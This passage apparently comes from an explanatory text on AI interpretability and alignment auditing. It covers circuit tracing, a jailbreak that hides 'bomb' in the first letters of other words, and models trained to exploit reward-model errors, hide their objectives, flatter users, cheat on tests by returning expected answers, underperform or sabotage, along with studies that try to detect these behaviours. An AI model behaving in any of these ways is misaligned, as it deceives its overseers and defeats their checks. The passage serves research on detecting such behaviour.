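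When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They also traced which internal features had led to the answer, and found two paths running in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92.
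2. The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. Of all the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

The model's explanation was partly right, because it had memorised the sum of 6 and 9, as many people have. But the researchers found no step in which it carried a 1. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often explain their choices using general beliefs instead of direct knowledge of how they made them.

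Lindsey and colleagues also found the last-digit feature active in texts that contained no sums. For example, the model used it to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected. A psychologist who tested the model only on arithmetic would have had no reason to check journal references.

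Behavioural experiments could still help distinguish the two methods. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 will answer 85, which is too low, whereas someone who misjudges the size of the sum could answer 85 or 105. But the model would have to make enough mistakes for a pattern to appear.

Tracing can also correct a natural interpretation of behaviour. In another test, the researchers hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words and asked the model how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to answer, then refused to continue. The traced features suggested that it had produced the letters separately and had not represented the whole word until it had written it, even though it appeared to have understood the request from the start.

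The tracing could not explain why the model did not refuse as soon as the word appeared, because the method leaves out inactive features and much of what attention heads do. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the word with the request for instructions. When they strengthened a feature representing bomb-making, the model could refuse immediately. The tracing supplied the candidates, but the explanation came from a guess and an intervention.

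### Networks with known circuits

Researchers studying Claude have no list of correct circuits to check their results against, but they can test circuit-finding methods on small networks built to run a known program. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights.

One such program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the text "a x x b", it should give 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The transformer marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to each position. Because researchers know which connections do this, they can count a method's mistakes. If the true circuit has eight connections and a method reports ten, six of them correct, it has found 75 per cent of the circuit, and 40 per cent of the connections it reported are wrong.

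Conmy and colleagues also tested their automated method on two compiled transformers, and with suitable settings it recovered both circuits exactly. This shows that the method can work, but compiled networks are unusually easy to interpret. Most of their weights are zero, and each quantity is stored in its own place, whereas trained networks often spread a quantity over many units.

Rohan Gupta and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic in *InterpBench* (2024). They trained networks so that changing a chosen part had the same effect as changing the matching step of a program, and so that parts outside the circuit did not affect the output. The weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks, but researchers still know the circuit. One of the networks performs a task like the one about who received the mango from Kristi. A method that succeeds on these networks may still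 fail on a language model whose circuits are larger or less tidy.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Another kind of test uses a planted behaviour instead of a planted circuit. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers taught the model about supposed errors in this scoring and trained it to exploit them. For example, it learned that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal what it was doing. Anthropic later made a public version by training another model on documents that described 52 such errors. This version also concealed its objective under hostile questioning.

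Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. Because it lacked the training data as well as the weights, its failure does not by itself show the value of looking inside a model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, success depended heavily on having samples of the training data. The successful teams also used both interpretability tools and behavioural tests, so comparing the four teams cannot show how much each method contributed.

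A team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore gave the task to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling several agents' findings raised this to 42 per cent.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 56 models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned a behaviour from documents describing it, and others from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

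The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. The table includes the best tools and two that did worse than chatting alone.

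| Extra tool | Uses the model's internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | No | 35.5% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | No | 51.6% |
| Records of tests by another auditing agent, Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

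In the three best tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts and collected the answers. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than chatting. The investigator often did not use them, or used them badly, for example by supplying opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

Tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they did worse than chatting alone on models that had received the stronger training against confessing.

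One of the planted behaviours was a bias against laws regulating AI. In one set of runs, the investigator found it in one of 16 attempts by chatting alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features related to AI regulation and criticism of government, asked about them, and found the bias eight times. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, helped the investigator find it 14 times. Two of the best behavioural tools helped the investigator find it 15 times.

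Another behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped to find this. When the researchers made the model write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the clue it needed. The investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour.

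An investigator can also get the right evidence from an internal tool and still not reach the right conclusion. Some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. Sparse autoencoders revealed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. The activation changes meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have.

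### What the comparison can establish

These results compare particular versions of the tools. The sparse autoencoders and activation oracles worked on activations from 50 general prompts, while the best behavioural tools could generate new prompts to follow up a suspicion. Sheshadri and colleagues improved both kinds of tool before the main tests, but an internal tool that could choose its own prompts might do better, as might a more capable investigator.

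The way some models were trained also helped the behavioural tools. Asking a model to continue plain text revealed the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained on documents, probably because the task resembled their training and led them to repeat what they had read. A model that develops a fault by itself may never have read a description of it, and so may have nothing to repeat. On the models that were trained on conversations and more strongly trained against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

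The ranking changes with the task too. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes three tests in which models kept a secret, such as a word they had learned not to say. On all three tests, the oracles beat earlier tools that use the model's internals, and on two they matched or beat the best behavioural methods. The strongest behavioural method across the three was to have the model finish a user's message beginning with words like "The secret is". Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which behavioural access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

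Much of the difficulty of auditing a model comes from concealment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own auditing process on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and on two harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model. Because the test included only five models, it is weak evidence about the rate of false alarms. It also provides little evidence about whether the process would catch a saboteur that hides.

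*Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a doubt about all such tests. Researchers plant the behaviours by training a model on a narrow set of examples, and the results can depend heavily on how they train it. A tool that finds planted behaviours may therefore be less useful for behaviours that arise during ordinary training, where researchers don't know in advance what there is to find.
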